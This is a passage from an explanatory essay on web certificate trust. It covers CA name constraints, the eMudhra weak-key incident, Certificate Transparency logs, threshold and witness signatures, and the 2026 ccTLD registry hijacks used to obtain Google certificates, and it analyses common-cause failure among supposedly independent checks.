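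MCS was supposed to be a CA, and it signed the false certificates directly, so a path length of zero would not have blocked them. A name constraint listing MCS's own domains would have. CNNIC did limit MCS to those domains, but only in a contract, which browsers cannot check.

Google and CNNIC believed that nobody had used the certificates outside MCS's test network. Google nevertheless stopped accepting CNNIC's roots, because CNNIC had given its authority to an organisation unfit to hold it. For a limited time, Google still accepted existing certificates on a public list. TurkTrust, which had given away the same authority by accident, received a much milder punishment. Chrome stopped showing the special mark for TurkTrust's extended validation certificates, which are more thoroughly checked, and Mozilla paused adding a new TurkTrust root.

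Other CAs had delegated this power deliberately. Princeton CITP's *Turktrust Certificate Authority Errors Demonstrate The Risk of "Subordinate" Certificates* (2013) reports that Trustwave, an American CA, admitted selling intermediate certificates to third parties for interception, which Mozilla declared unacceptable. The CA Security Council (2014), an industry group, then stated that none of its members issued unconstrained intermediates for this purpose. Browsers could not enforce this promise or CNNIC's contract.

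### Limits that browsers impose on roots

The procedure in RFC 5280 takes the trust anchor as given and lets software ignore any limits in a root's own certificate. Those limits therefore work only if the browser enforces them. The browser may also add limits that are not in the root's certificate, for instance by starting the check with a shorter list of permitted names.

Google first did something like this in December 2013 to ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency. An intermediate authority under ANSSI's root had signed certificates for Google domains. According to Softpedia's *French Certificate Authority ANSSI Detects Erroneously Issued Certificates*, the intermediate belonged to the French Treasury, and ANSSI blamed human error. Google's *Further improving digital certificate security* (2013) adds that a commercial device had used the intermediate's certificate to inspect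 traffic on a private network, with the users' knowledge. Google announced that Chrome would accept ANSSI's root only for .fr and the domains of twelve French overseas territories.

The Indian case in July 2014 was more serious. India's Controller of Certifying Authorities (India CCA) ran a root that Microsoft accepted, and the National Informatics Centre, a government body, held several intermediate certificates under it. Google's *Maintaining digital certificate security* (2014) reports that India CCA's investigation found a compromise at the centre and four false certificates, three for Google domains and one for Yahoo. Google knew of others and concluded that the extent of the breach was unknown. India CCA had revoked the centre's intermediates, but Google held India CCA responsible for everything under its root and decided to limit that root in Chrome to seven domains, including India's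 government and academic domains and those of two banks.

When browser makers could not establish the extent of DigiNotar's breach, they removed the company completely. Limiting a root to certain domains is less drastic. It blocks any undiscovered false certificates for sites outside those domains, while the websites of the root's main customers keep working. This suits a national CA, whose customers mostly have names under a few domains, but it would not have worked for Comodo, whose customers had names across many domains. Even for TurkTrust, the right limit was not obvious. Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla listed a root limited to .tr and .ir among the options. A reader of Google's notice had pointed out that few CAs accepted customers from Iran because of banking embargoes.

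### Why name constraints stayed uncommon

Older software was one obstacle to using name constraints. A CA can mark a field in a certificate as critical, and software that does not understand a critical field must reject the certificate. RFC 5280 requires CAs to mark name constraints as critical, so people whose software did not support them could not reach sites certified by a constrained CA. If the CA leaves the field non-critical, that software ignores the limit and accepts the CA's certificates for any name.

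The Baseline Requirements, which CAs and browser makers agree in the CA/Browser Forum, make an explicit exception. Their section *Technically Constrained TLS Subordinate CA Name Constraints* says that the name constraints field should be critical but may be non-critical where older applications need it. It also requires constrained CAs to list the IP addresses they may certify as well as domain names, or to exclude IP addresses altogether. Otherwise, a CA limited to bank.example could still certify any IP address, because in RFC 5280 a permitted list restricts only the type of name it contains.

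Granting unlimited authority is also more convenient, because a constrained CA needs a new certificate whenever it wants to serve a domain outside its list. The CA that grants unlimited authority avoids issuing these extra certificates, but much of the risk falls on websites that are customers of neither CA.

In 2013 the CA/Browser Forum (2013) tried to make the limits more attractive by relaxing other rules for constrained CAs. One of these rules barred status servers from returning "good" for certificates they had no record of, as DigiNotar's had done. Constrained CAs did not have to follow it, presumably because a false certificate from one of them could do less damage.

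Mozilla's current rules discourage CAs without technical limits. According to Mozilla's *CA/Forbidden or Problematic Practices*, a root CA must disclose its full hierarchy, and a CA run by an outside organisation must go through public discussion unless it meets an exception. Mozilla has a separate process for outside CAs without technical limits. An organisation that needs certificates only for its own domains therefore has a reason to accept those limits.

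### Inside the permitted names

Name constraints reduce a relying party's exposure, but they are no evidence that a CA checks applicants properly. The domains Chrome permits for India CCA include the Reserve Bank of India's. If an intruder took over a CA under that root, Chrome's limit would block a false certificate for Google but not one for the Reserve Bank.

National limits also do little to protect citizens from their own government. Princeton CITP describes an attack in which a government compels a local CA to issue an intermediate certificate and uses it for surveillance. The false certificate from EGO's firewall covered about forty names, including Google's Turkish address, google.com.tr. Limiting TurkTrust to .tr would have blocked that certificate, because every name in a certificate must be permitted, but it would have allowed one for google.com.tr alone.

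Cross-signing creates another gap because the limits apply only to chains that include the constrained certificate. If another CA has signed the same key without limits, a browser can accept a chain that avoids them. This possibility came up in *Your opinion on misissuance under name constrained ICAs* (2021), a Mozilla policy list discussion of whether a constrained CA breaks the rules by certifying a name outside its limits. Ryan Sleevi, speaking for Chrome, said it does not if it has properly validated the domain, although browsers will reject the certificate. He added that a constrained CA must follow the same rules as any other, including for the names it is allowed to certify.

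## eMudhra, 2026: guessable signing keys and the role of public logs

Path length and name constraints limit what a CA can sign, but they don't stop other people from signing with its private key. In October 2026 a researcher showed that the private keys of eight intermediate CAs belonging to eMudhra, a company based in Bengaluru, India, were whole numbers below 256. One of them was 4. Anyone could work out the keys from the public certificates in under a second and then sign a certificate for any website.

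eMudhra was an established authority. Mithun MK, in *How eMudhra, India's biggest digital certificate firm, became part of the internet's trust list*, dates its acceptance by browsers to 2018. The eight intermediates chained to roots that Mozilla, Microsoft, Apple and Chrome all accepted, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a web page that helped software makers respond. Hanno Böck (2026), in *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key*, writes that no earlier incident had fully exposed private keys able to issue trusted web certificates.

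### A private key equal to 4

eMudhra's keys used P-384, a standard elliptic curve for digital signatures. The curve comes with a rule for adding two points to get a third, and with a fixed starting point, G, that everyone knows. The private key is a whole number, d. The public key is the point d × G, meaning G added to itself d times.

A computer can calculate d × G quickly even when d is very large. It doubles G to get 2 × G, doubles that to get 4 × G, and so on, then adds together the results it needs, which takes less than a thousand steps. Nobody knows a comparably fast way to calculate d from the public key. The best general methods take roughly as many steps as the square root of the number of possible keys. P-384 has about 10^115 possible keys, so an attacker would need more than 10^57 steps.

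That protection holds only if d is chosen at random from the whole 384-bit range. If an attacker knows that d is small, or that a faulty program derived it from something predictable such as the time of day, the attacker can try every candidate. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust*, did this for eMudhra's certificates, calculating 1 × G, 2 × G, 3 × G and so on until the result matched the public key, which takes at most 255 steps. The six CAs for websites had the keys 4, 56, 115, 155, 156 and 230, and the two for signing software had 66 and 237. The probability that a properly random key falls below 256 is less than 1 in 10^113, so chance cannot explain even one of these keys.

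The point 4 × G is a valid public key, and the certificates passed every structural check. The researcher who reported them, known only as Wayne, used all eight private keys to sign the message "We have a problem here" as proof that the keys were guessable.

### What happened at the ceremony

A CA normally creates its signing keys at a key ceremony, where staff follow a script and the keys stay inside tamper-resistant hardware. eMudhra held the ceremony for these keys on 30 April 2025. Some customers wanted their certificates handled in the United States or Europe, so the company planned to export the new keys to data centres there. The hardware encrypts ("wraps") a key before exporting it, and the receiving hardware decrypts ("unwraps") it. Staff rehearsed this step during the ceremony, as an approved departure from the usual procedure.

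*Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes the company's explanations to Mozilla and Google. According to eMudhra, the hardware first generated sound keys. A script then wrapped, unwrapped and re-imported each one, which left two keys with the same label for each CA. The re-imported keys differed from the originals, and staff used them by mistake when they prepared the certificates. eMudhra blamed a flaw in the script, but its statements did not explain how a flaw in exporting keys could produce single-byte numbers.

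Hochstein observes that a customer requirement meant to improve security and a test meant to catch mistakes both helped cause the failure, because each made the ceremony more complicated. A simple comparison of the public key in each new certificate with that of the original would have revealed the mismatch that day.

A warning came about a month later. Sectigo, another CA, noticed that the signatures on the revocation lists for six eMudhra intermediates were invalid. According to Mozilla Bugzilla, the public tracker where CAs report and explain their mistakes, Sectigo's first email, on 3 June 2025, was quarantined. eMudhra acknowledged a second one two days later. eMudhra attributed the invalid signatures to a wrong key configuration and signed the lists again with the key that matched each certificate.

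In hindsight, the software had probably signed the lists with the sound keys, which did not match the certificates. If so, the repair replaced the sound keys with the guessable ones. The invalid signatures were the best available clue that two sets of keys existed, but eMudhra treated them as a configuration problem.

### What an audit is evidence of

Browser makers require CAs to pass regular audits. The *Independent Assurance Report* on an earlier eMudhra ceremony, in which the company generated ten root keys in Bangalore on 8 February 2024, gives an idea of what these audits cover. The auditors gave an opinion on management's statement about how it had generated and protected the keys. They examined the script and the controls around it, among other things. The report does not cover the intermediates made in April 2025, when the company departed from its usual procedure.

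An audit of this kind is evidence that a company has sensible procedures and followed them on the occasions the auditors examined. It is much weaker evidence that a particular key is sound, because a fully documented key ceremony can still produce a guessable key, such as the number 4. Testing the key would have taken less than a second and required no access to eMudhra.

DigiNotar and TurkTrust had also passed audits before their failures became public. Every CA that browsers accept has passed an audit, so every such CA that fails will have passed one too, and these failures alone don't show that audits are worthless. The value of a pass as evidence depends on how much more often careful CAs pass than careless ones. Suppose one CA in ten is careless, and 90 per cent of careless CAs and 99 per cent of careful ones pass. A pass then lowers the chance that a CA is careless from 10 per cent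 to about 9. Nobody has published the real rates, but a relying party who treats a pass as strong evidence is assuming that careless CAs often fail.

### Cross-signing gave the keys a second route

CAs usually buy a cross-signature so that software without their own root will accept their certificates through another CA's root. In May 2025 Sectigo, formerly Comodo's certificate business, cross-signed all eight intermediates from a root called AAA Certificate Services, so each weak key appeared in two certificates, one signed by eMudhra and one by Sectigo. A forged certificate for Alice's bank could chain to either root.

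eMudhra said that it had sent Sectigo the signing requests made with the weak keys. A CA normally signs such a request with the private key in question, which proves that the applicant has the key. It does not prove that nobody else has it. Whatever else Sectigo checked, it missed a fault that Helme could find on a laptop in under a second.

The cross-signatures exposed people whose software had never included eMudhra's root. These people had accepted Sectigo, perhaps without knowing it, and Sectigo had vouched for eMudhra. The cross-signatures also made the repair harder. Deleting eMudhra's root closes only one of the two routes, and deleting Sectigo's root would make software reject the genuine websites that depend on it. The *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* page offered separate test addresses for the two routes, since a program might have closed only one.

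### Blocking, withdrawal and the November widening

Mozilla received Wayne's report at 20:06 UTC on Saturday 17 October 2026. It had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59, according to Jackson's post to Mozilla's policy mailing list, *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Chrome blocked them the same evening. After the Comodo breach, Mozilla had to issue a software update to block the certificates, but it now has a central list of revoked certificates that reaches installed copies of Firefox without an update or a restart. Chrome has a similar system.

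Apple began blocking the certificates on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. Mozilla made the case public on the 20th and removed the eMudhra root that had signed the intermediates from the list of roots it publishes for other software. eMudhra and Sectigo revoked their certificates for the weak keys. Apple also blocked the eMudhra root on 23 October.

India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued an advisory on 21 October (Kumar, *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates*, 2026). The government ordered an investigation the same day (Hindustan Times, *Centre orders probe as Bengaluru firm eMudhra's key-making error leaves holes*, 2026).

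On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that its board had decided to leave the global website-certificate business voluntarily. EconoTimes' *eMudhra Board Decides to Exit SSL/TLS Certificate Business After Weak Keys* (2026) reported that the business made up about 1 per cent of the company's revenue and that customers would get free replacement certificates from partner firms. A week later the company hired the accounting firm KPMG for an independent review, according to webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026).

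In November, iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reported the revocation of eight more CAs and Microsoft's withdrawal of trust. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* file was still open on 10 November, and it links to complaints that two Indian government sites, including the one where small businesses register, no longer loaded. Like DigiNotar, eMudhra was small enough for browser makers to remove, and in both cases this disrupted some public services in the company's own country.

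### How Certificate Transparency works

After the 2011 breaches, Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency, a system that records website certificates in public logs. The logs make it very hard to use a false certificate in secret, though they do not stop a CA, or someone who has its key, from signing one. Messaging services have since adopted similar logs for their users' keys.

A certificate reaches the logs and the browser in this order:

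1. The CA sends a draft of the certificate to several logs, which different organisations run.
2. Each log checks that the draft chains to a root it knows. It then returns a signed timestamp, which commits the operator to adding the certificate to the public record within a set time, typically a day.
3. The CA puts the timestamps into the final certificate and signs it.
4. The browser rejects the certificate unless it carries valid timestamps from enough logs that the browser recognises. Chrome requires at least two, from logs with different operators.
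5. Programs called monitors read every new entry, and can alert a bank when a certificate for its name appears that it did not order.

The structure of the log lets the public check that the operators keep their commitments. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Nobody can feasibly find two different pieces of data with the same hash. A log with eight certificates calculates a hash for each one, h1 to h8. It then hashes these in pairs, so that h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 together, and hashes the results in pairs to get h1234 and h5678. Hashing those two together gives a single top hash, which the operator signs. This arrangement is called a Merkle tree, and changing any certificate changes the top hash.

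An inclusion proof shows that the log contains a particular certificate. Someone who holds certificate 3 can calculate h3 and needs only h4, h12 and h5678 from the log. Combining h3 with h4 gives h34, combining h12 with h34 gives h1234, and combining h1234 with h5678 should give the signed top hash. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a billion certificates needs about thirty hashes.

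A consistency proof shows that the log has only added entries. Suppose it had four certificates yesterday, with the top hash h1234, and has eight today. The log supplies h5678. If hashing h1234 with h5678 gives today's top hash, the first four entries are unchanged. An operator who had deleted or altered one of them could not produce a value that, hashed with h1234, gives today's top hash.

These proofs catch an operator who rewrites the record, but they catch one who shows different trees to different people only if those people compare the top hashes they received. Browsers mostly check the timestamps and leave the proofs to separate auditing programs, so their users rely on others to compare the hashes. Requiring timestamps from two operators helps, because both would have to cheat.

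### Why browser users were protected

Someone who had worked out that a key was 4 could have forged a certificate for Alice's bank. If the attacker had kept the forgery out of the logs, Chrome would have rejected it because it lacked their timestamps. If the attacker had submitted it, the logs would probably have accepted it because it chained to a known root. Chrome would then have accepted it too, but the forgery would have been on public record.

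The logs contain no certificates from these intermediates. Chrome's team concluded that no forged certificate could have worked in Chrome by default, and the *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* page extends this to Firefox, Edge and Safari. The conclusion is sound as long as the log operators kept their commitments. It also depends on eMudhra never having used these CAs for websites, because otherwise any forgeries would have been mixed in with genuine log entries. eMudhra said only one of the new CAs had gone into service, presumably one for signing software.

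The logs cannot rule out misuse of the two CAs for signing software, because certificates of that kind do not have to appear in them. eMudhra reported no evidence of misuse, according to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026), but this carries little weight. Someone who calculated these keys from public certificates had no reason to access eMudhra's systems, where a break-in might have left traces.

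### Software with its own list of roots

Much software makes secure connections without a browser. Helme names curl, a common tool for downloading files, along with git and programming languages such as Python, Go and Java. By default, most of these accept any chain that ends at a root in a file on disk, without checking for revocation or log timestamps, so revoking the intermediates did not protect them.

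Many of those files are copies of Mozilla's list. Mozilla decides which roots are safe to accept in Firefox, where log timestamps and rapid blocking limit the damage a bad CA can do. Software that copies the list gets Mozilla's judgment about CAs without those protections. In Jøsang's terms, such software uses a recommendation for a wider purpose than it was made for. Jackson explained that removing eMudhra's root from the published list was unnecessary for Firefox, and that Mozilla did it for users of these copies.

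The consequences could be worse than a stolen password. Many installation programs download a script over a secure connection and run it immediately, relying on the certificate alone, so an attacker who controlled the network could have substituted their own script. The servers companies use to build software do much the same, often while holding the keys needed to publish it. Schneier (2026), in *Compromised TLS Certificates*, quotes an Ars Technica report according to which the threat was most immediate for users of VPNs, which carry internet traffic through an encrypted tunnel, in countries whose governments might intercept that traffic.

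Updates came out within days for Go, Node.js, Python's certificate package and the main versions of Linux, but someone has to install them. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who expected many household devices, forgotten Linux machines and tools that ship their own copies of the roots to go without the updates for a very long time. It also quotes Apple's warning that some command-line tools on the Mac, including curl and git, ignore Apple's block. Users could remove the roots from the tools' file by hand, but might lose access to genuine sites.

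Attempts to use the keys after the disclosure are easier to count than earlier ones. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, examined the later attempts in *4 real?* (2026) and estimated how much of the internet remained exposed. A second-hand summary, AiSeek's *Cloudflare logged about 22,000 TLS handshake attempts using eight weak eMudhra keys* (2026), reports that these attempts occurred within one week. In about 160 of them, the certificate did not cover the name the connecting program asked for. Many of the attempts may have come from researchers testing whether systems were still vulnerable, so neither number is a count of attacks.

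### Public for almost eighteen months

eMudhra had to publish its new intermediates in a public database of CA certificates within a week. It did so on 9 May 2025, two days late, as Naveen Kumar ML of eMudhra, in *Delayed Publication of Issuing CA Certificates In CCADB*, acknowledged at the time. Anyone could have downloaded them and found the keys from then on. Browser makers learned of the problem more than seventeen months later.

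Böck describes how this happened even though people were checking for weak keys. He develops badkeys, a tool that searches public keys for known weaknesses, and regularly ran it on every certificate in that database. In November 2025 Theo Buehler proposed that badkeys test for elliptic-curve keys with small private values. Böck thought the idea was sensible and had already written a script that generated such keys for values up to 16 on the most common curves. Checking for those keys would have caught only one of the eight, the one with a private value of 4, but that would have been enough to raise the alarm.

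Böck held off because he wanted a more elegant method that could cover many more values without a long list of known bad keys. One option was baby-step giant-step, which finds a d below some limit N by storing the first √N multiples of G. It then moves from the public key in jumps of √N until it reaches a stored point. About two million steps cover a trillion possible keys. Another candidate, Pollard's kangaroo, was too complicated to add quickly, and Böck spent most of the following months on weaknesses in a different type of key. badkeys already recognised the P-384 test keys 2 and 3, because Google had published them as examples for programmers.

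Wayne eventually found the eMudhra keys with Google's paranoid_crypto, a project similar to badkeys. It already had some checks for elliptic-curve keys, which Böck had overlooked.

Adding the simple list in November 2025 would have shortened the exposure by about eleven months. The data were public, an expert was scanning them, and someone had described the right test, but no browser maker, auditor or cross-signer required a CA to pass it before accepting the CA. Certificate monitors would not have helped, because they look for unexpected names and these certificates named eMudhra correctly. Since the disclosure, many people have searched for other small keys, and as of 3 December Böck knew of none reported in use.

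## Requiring several independent signers or checks

Anyone who worked out one of eMudhra's keys could have signed for any website, because most software accepts a chain in which a single CA vouches for the site. One remedy is to require several parties to agree. In a t-of-n scheme, a statement needs approval from any t of n parties. With 2-of-3, an attacker has to defeat two parties, and the owner can still get approval after losing one. Chrome applies this principle by requiring timestamps from two log operators, and PGP applies it by letting three partly trusted people together vouch for a key.

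Extra signers or checks add much less security if one cause can defeat them all. In September 2026, attackers obtained certificates for Google's domains even though certificate authorities already had to check every applicant from several places at once.

### Splitting a key

In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret among n people so that any t of them can recover it. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. A dealer works modulo 11, where numbers wrap round after 10 as hours do on a clock. The dealer picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line f(x) = 7 + 5x, which has the secret at x = 0. The three shares are points on the line:

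- f(1) = 12, which is 1 modulo 11
- f(2) = 17, which is 6
- f(3) = 22, which is 0

Two points determine a line, so the first two people can recover the secret from their shares, 1 and 6. They subtract the shares to get the slope, 6 − 1 = 5, then step back from x = 1 to x = 0 to get 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. One person alone learns nothing about the secret. The first person knows that f(1) = 1, but each of the eleven possible secrets fits that share with exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely. For a larger t, the dealer replaces the line with a curve that t points determine.

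Threshold signatures let the holders of a signing key use it without putting it back together on one machine, where an attacker could steal it. The first two people could also have recovered the secret as 2 × f(1) − f(2) = 2 − 6 = −4, again 7. In a type of signature called BLS, the signature on a message is d × H, where d is the private key and H is a point on an elliptic curve calculated from the message. The first person calculates f(1) × H and the second f(2) × H. Twice the first result minus the second is d × H, the complete signature, so nobody has to assemble d. The relying party checks the result like any other BLS signature.

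Splitting a signing key among several holders helps protect it from theft, but signatures can go wrong in other ways. Splitting one of eMudhra's guessable keys among ten people would not have stopped an attacker from guessing it. The holders can also all approve the same false statement. If a dealer creates the shares, the dealer knows the whole key, which the holders can avoid by generating it jointly.

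### Witnesses who must sign first

Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2016), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, proposed that software should reject an authority's statement until a large group of outside witnesses has signed it too. Thousands of separate signatures would be slow to send and check, so their system, CoSi, combines them into one.

Each witness i has a private key xᵢ and a public key xᵢ × G, where G is the curve's fixed starting point. The group's public key, X, is the sum of the public keys. To sign a statement:

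1. Each witness picks a random one-time number vᵢ and sends vᵢ × G to the leader. The witnesses form a tree, and each adds up the values from those below before passing on the sum. The total is V.
2. The leader hashes V together with the statement to get a number c, and sends c back down the tree.
3. Each witness who accepts the statement returns rᵢ = vᵢ − c × xᵢ. The tree adds these up to r.

The relying party checks that r × G + c × X equals V. The terms containing c cancel, which leaves the sum of the vᵢ × G. If some witnesses were offline, the signature identifies them and the relying party decides how many absences to tolerate. In a test of the prototype, more than 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in under two seconds.

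A witness's signature means the witness has seen the statement and found nothing obviously wrong with it. Witnesses usually can't tell whether a CA checked a bank's identity properly, but they make it very hard to keep a false statement secret. If each top hash in Certificate Transparency needed the witnesses' signatures, a log operator who wanted to show different trees to different people would have to persuade enough witnesses to sign two conflicting versions. The relying party can also check a combined signature without contacting anyone, which helps when an attacker controls the network.

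### Checking a domain from several places

Before certifying a website, a CA usually asks the applicant to place a random value on the site or in its records in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. The CA then looks for the value. Its request travels along routes that networks announce to one another, many of which they accept without proof. A network that falsely announces a bank's addresses can receive the CA's request and answer it.

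In *Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP* (2018), Birge-Lee, Sun and colleagues carried out this attack on their own servers and obtained certificates from five leading CAs, including Comodo and Let's Encrypt. BGP is the protocol for announcing routes. In February 2022, thieves used the method against KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange. They hijacked the route to a server that supplied a script to the exchange, obtained a certificate for the server, replaced the script and stole about $2 million.

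In multi-perspective validation, the CA repeats its check from several distant locations. A false route often reaches only part of the internet, so some checks still reach the real server and the CA refuses the request. Let's Encrypt adopted this in 2020. The CA/Browser Forum made it compulsory for all CAs from March 2025, and since September 2025 a CA has had to refuse a certificate when too many remote checks disagree with its own. The minimum number of remote locations started at two and rises in stages. By September 2026 it was four, in addition to the CA's own location, and at most one of the four results could disagree.

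### The hijacks of .gh, .sl and .as

Every country-code ending has a registry, an organisation that records which servers hold the official DNS records for each name under it. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) reports that attackers compromised the endings of Ghana (.gh), Sierra Leone (.sl) and American Samoa (.as). The attackers changed the official records for selected names and used the altered records to obtain certificates for several Google domains and for other organisations. They did not break into Google's systems, and Google had no reason to believe the CAs had done anything wrong.

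Multi-perspective validation could not help, because the attackers had falsified the registry's records rather than the network routes. Even if a CA checks from four continents, every request starts from the registry's directory and ends at whichever server the attackers have entered there. Sakis (2026), in *Gefälschte Google-Zertifikate*, points out that people who run their own DNS software to avoid relying on a provider have the same problem, because that software still learns from the registry which servers to ask.

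Google did not list the certificates, but the Certificate Transparency logs contain them. The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026) counted twelve for seven Google and YouTube domains. Let's Encrypt issued eleven and ZeroSSL, a Sectigo service, issued one. Domain Brief's *Angreifer kapern .gh, .sl und .as und erhalten Zertifikate für Google-Domains* gives the dates.

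| Ending | Issued | Domains | Revoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| .gh | 22 September | google.com.gh, youtube.com.gh | 26 September |
| .sl | 25 September | google.sl, google.com.sl, youtube.sl | 1 October (ZeroSSL's on 26 September) |
| .as | 27 September | google.as, youtube.as | 1 October |

The total for all victims is higher. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports that iTnews found 32 certificates by comparing the logs with Chrome's list of blocked certificates. Most of those for each country were issued within a period of about 90 minutes. Nobody has independently reproduced this count, and it can include only certificates that Chrome had blocked. *Attackers hijack country-code domains to impersonate Google and other services* (Arntz, 2026) quotes Google's warning that it could not guarantee it had found every affected domain. Google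 has not said how the attackers got in, or whether they used the certificates to intercept anyone's traffic.

The logs made the certificates public, but the response was slow compared with the attack. The .gh certificates stayed valid for four days, and the attackers obtained the first .as certificate about a day after the CA revoked them. A false certificate for google.com.gh looks much like a genuine one in a log, so recognising it takes someone who knows which CA Google uses.

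Several safeguards that look separate relied on the same DNS records. A domain's owner can publish a CAA record listing the CAs allowed to issue certificates for the domain, and every CA must check it before issuing one. But CAA records are stored in DNS, so attackers who control a domain's DNS records can delete or replace them. Requiring a second CA to agree would not have stopped the attackers either, since Let's Encrypt and ZeroSSL both issued certificates for google.com.sl.

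DNSSEC, which adds signatures to DNS records, might not have helped. CircleID's *DNSSEC in Ghana* reports that about 99 per cent of measured users in Ghana rely on software that can check these signatures, but that the .gh registry still did not sign its records in late October. Signing them would have exposed records forged on their way to the user. But the registry vouches for the signing key of each domain below it, so someone who controls the registry may be able to replace that key too.

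Similar attacks had happened before. In *tg Certificates Issued by Let's Encrypt*, Cater (2017) noticed that Mozilla had blocked many new certificates for names under Togo's top-level domain, .tg, including google.tg. Wilson (2017) confirmed for Mozilla that the registry had had a problem and that other CAs had also issued such certificates. According to wthayer, in *Add attacker-controlled google.tg certificates to OneCRL*, Mozilla later had to block further google.tg certificates after what appeared to be another compromise. Between these attacks and those of 2026, the industry adopted multi-perspective validation, which addressed a different weakness.

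### What Google advised

Google recommends that domain owners watch the CT logs for all their domains, including regional and unused ones, and publish a strict CAA record that names both the permitted CA and the owner's account with it (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates*).

Once the registry has repaired its records after the hijack, the restored CAA record blocks the attacker from ordering more certificates. Without it, the attacker could still order them, because a CA may reuse a domain check passed during the hijack. According to The Hacker News, a CA can currently reuse a check for up to 200 days. The maximum will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and to 10 days in March 2029. Let's Encrypt reuses checks for 30 days and plans to reduce this to 7 hours by 2028.

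These measures shorten the time a registry hijack can do damage, but they do not prevent the first false certificate. Google says it will keep working to shorten the lifetimes of certificates and domain checks.

### The arithmetic of a shared fault

A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats several supposedly independent checks at once. A small calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose three signers each have a probability of 0.05 of being compromised in a given year, and any two of them can sign a false statement. If the compromises are independent, there are three ways to choose the pair:

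- exactly two compromised: 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.007125
- all three compromised: 0.05³ = 0.000125

The total is 0.00725, or about 0.7 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single signer.

Now suppose that 0.02 of each signer's 0.05 yearly risk of compromise comes from a shared fault that compromises all three, such as a flaw in software they all use. Let q be the probability that a signer is compromised separately in a year without the shared fault. Each signer's overall risk is still 0.05, so 0.02 + 0.98q = 0.05 and q is about 0.0306.

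- two or three compromised separately: 3q²(1 − q) + q³ ≈ 0.00275
- multiplied by the 0.98 chance of no shared fault: 0.0027
- plus the shared fault itself: 0.02 + 0.0027 = 0.0227

The risk is now about 2.3 per cent, three times the figure for independent signers. Nearly all of it comes from the shared fault, so adding signers barely reduces it.

| Scheme | Independent | With a shared fault of 0.02 |
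|---|---|---|
| One signer | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 2.0% |

Halving the probability of a shared fault to 0.01 would lower the 2-of-3 figure to about 1.5 per cent, a larger reduction than adding two signers would give. In the registry hijacks, the extreme case, the shared fault accounts for all of the risk, and extra vantage points do not reduce it.

### Independent authors, shared mistakes

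Signers can share a fault without sharing any equipment. In the 1970s and 1980s some engineers hoped to make critical software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. The argument that this would achieve very high reliability assumed that the versions would fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran it on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs. But at least two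 versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 125 such cases. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Algirdas Avižienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of the method, and his colleagues objected that the students had not followed a proper multi-version development process and had tested too little. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that the experiments at Los Angeles had also used students. They said they had tested only the assumption of independence and had never concluded that the method was useless. One experiment on one problem cannot establish how often other programs would fail together, but it shows that writing programs separately does not guarantee that they will fail independently.

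Eckhardt and Lee had explained why in a 1985 paper. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. A single version fails with probability E[θ], the average over all inputs. Two versions written separately both fail with probability E[θ²], which equals E[θ]² plus the variance of θ. They fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose a tenth of versions fail on each of the hardest 1 per cent of inputs, and none fail on the rest. A single version then fails on an average of one input in 1,000, and two versions both fail on one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as if they failed independently. The same reasoning applies to any group of checkers who find the same cases hard, including AI models trained on similar data.

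Voting can still be worthwhile. In *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version*, Hatton (1997) used Knight and Leveson's data to estimate that a vote among three versions would be about 45 times more reliable than one version. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have been more than 800 times more reliable.

Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989 that software versions written by deliberately different methods could fail together less often than independent versions would, if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for another. A domain check could use a different method too. The Hacker News reported that all the other certificates it found for google.com.gh, google.sl and google.as came from Google's own CA. A check that compared new requests with this history would have flagged the attackers' orders, because changing the registry's records does not change the logs.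 It would also flag a legitimate owner who switched to another CA.

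## Remembering a key instead of asking a third party: SSH and key pinning

A CA could check each new order against a domain's earlier certificates. A relying party can do something similar without any CA by storing the key that a server used last time and confirming that it uses the same one today. Trust on first use means accepting a key at first contact and raising an alarm if it later changes. Programmers have used SSH this way to log in to remote computers since the 1990s. Pinning means accepting only particular keys or authorities for a given party, even if other authorities vouch for different ones. Chrome's pinning exposed the false Google certificate in 2011.

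### What SSH stores and checks

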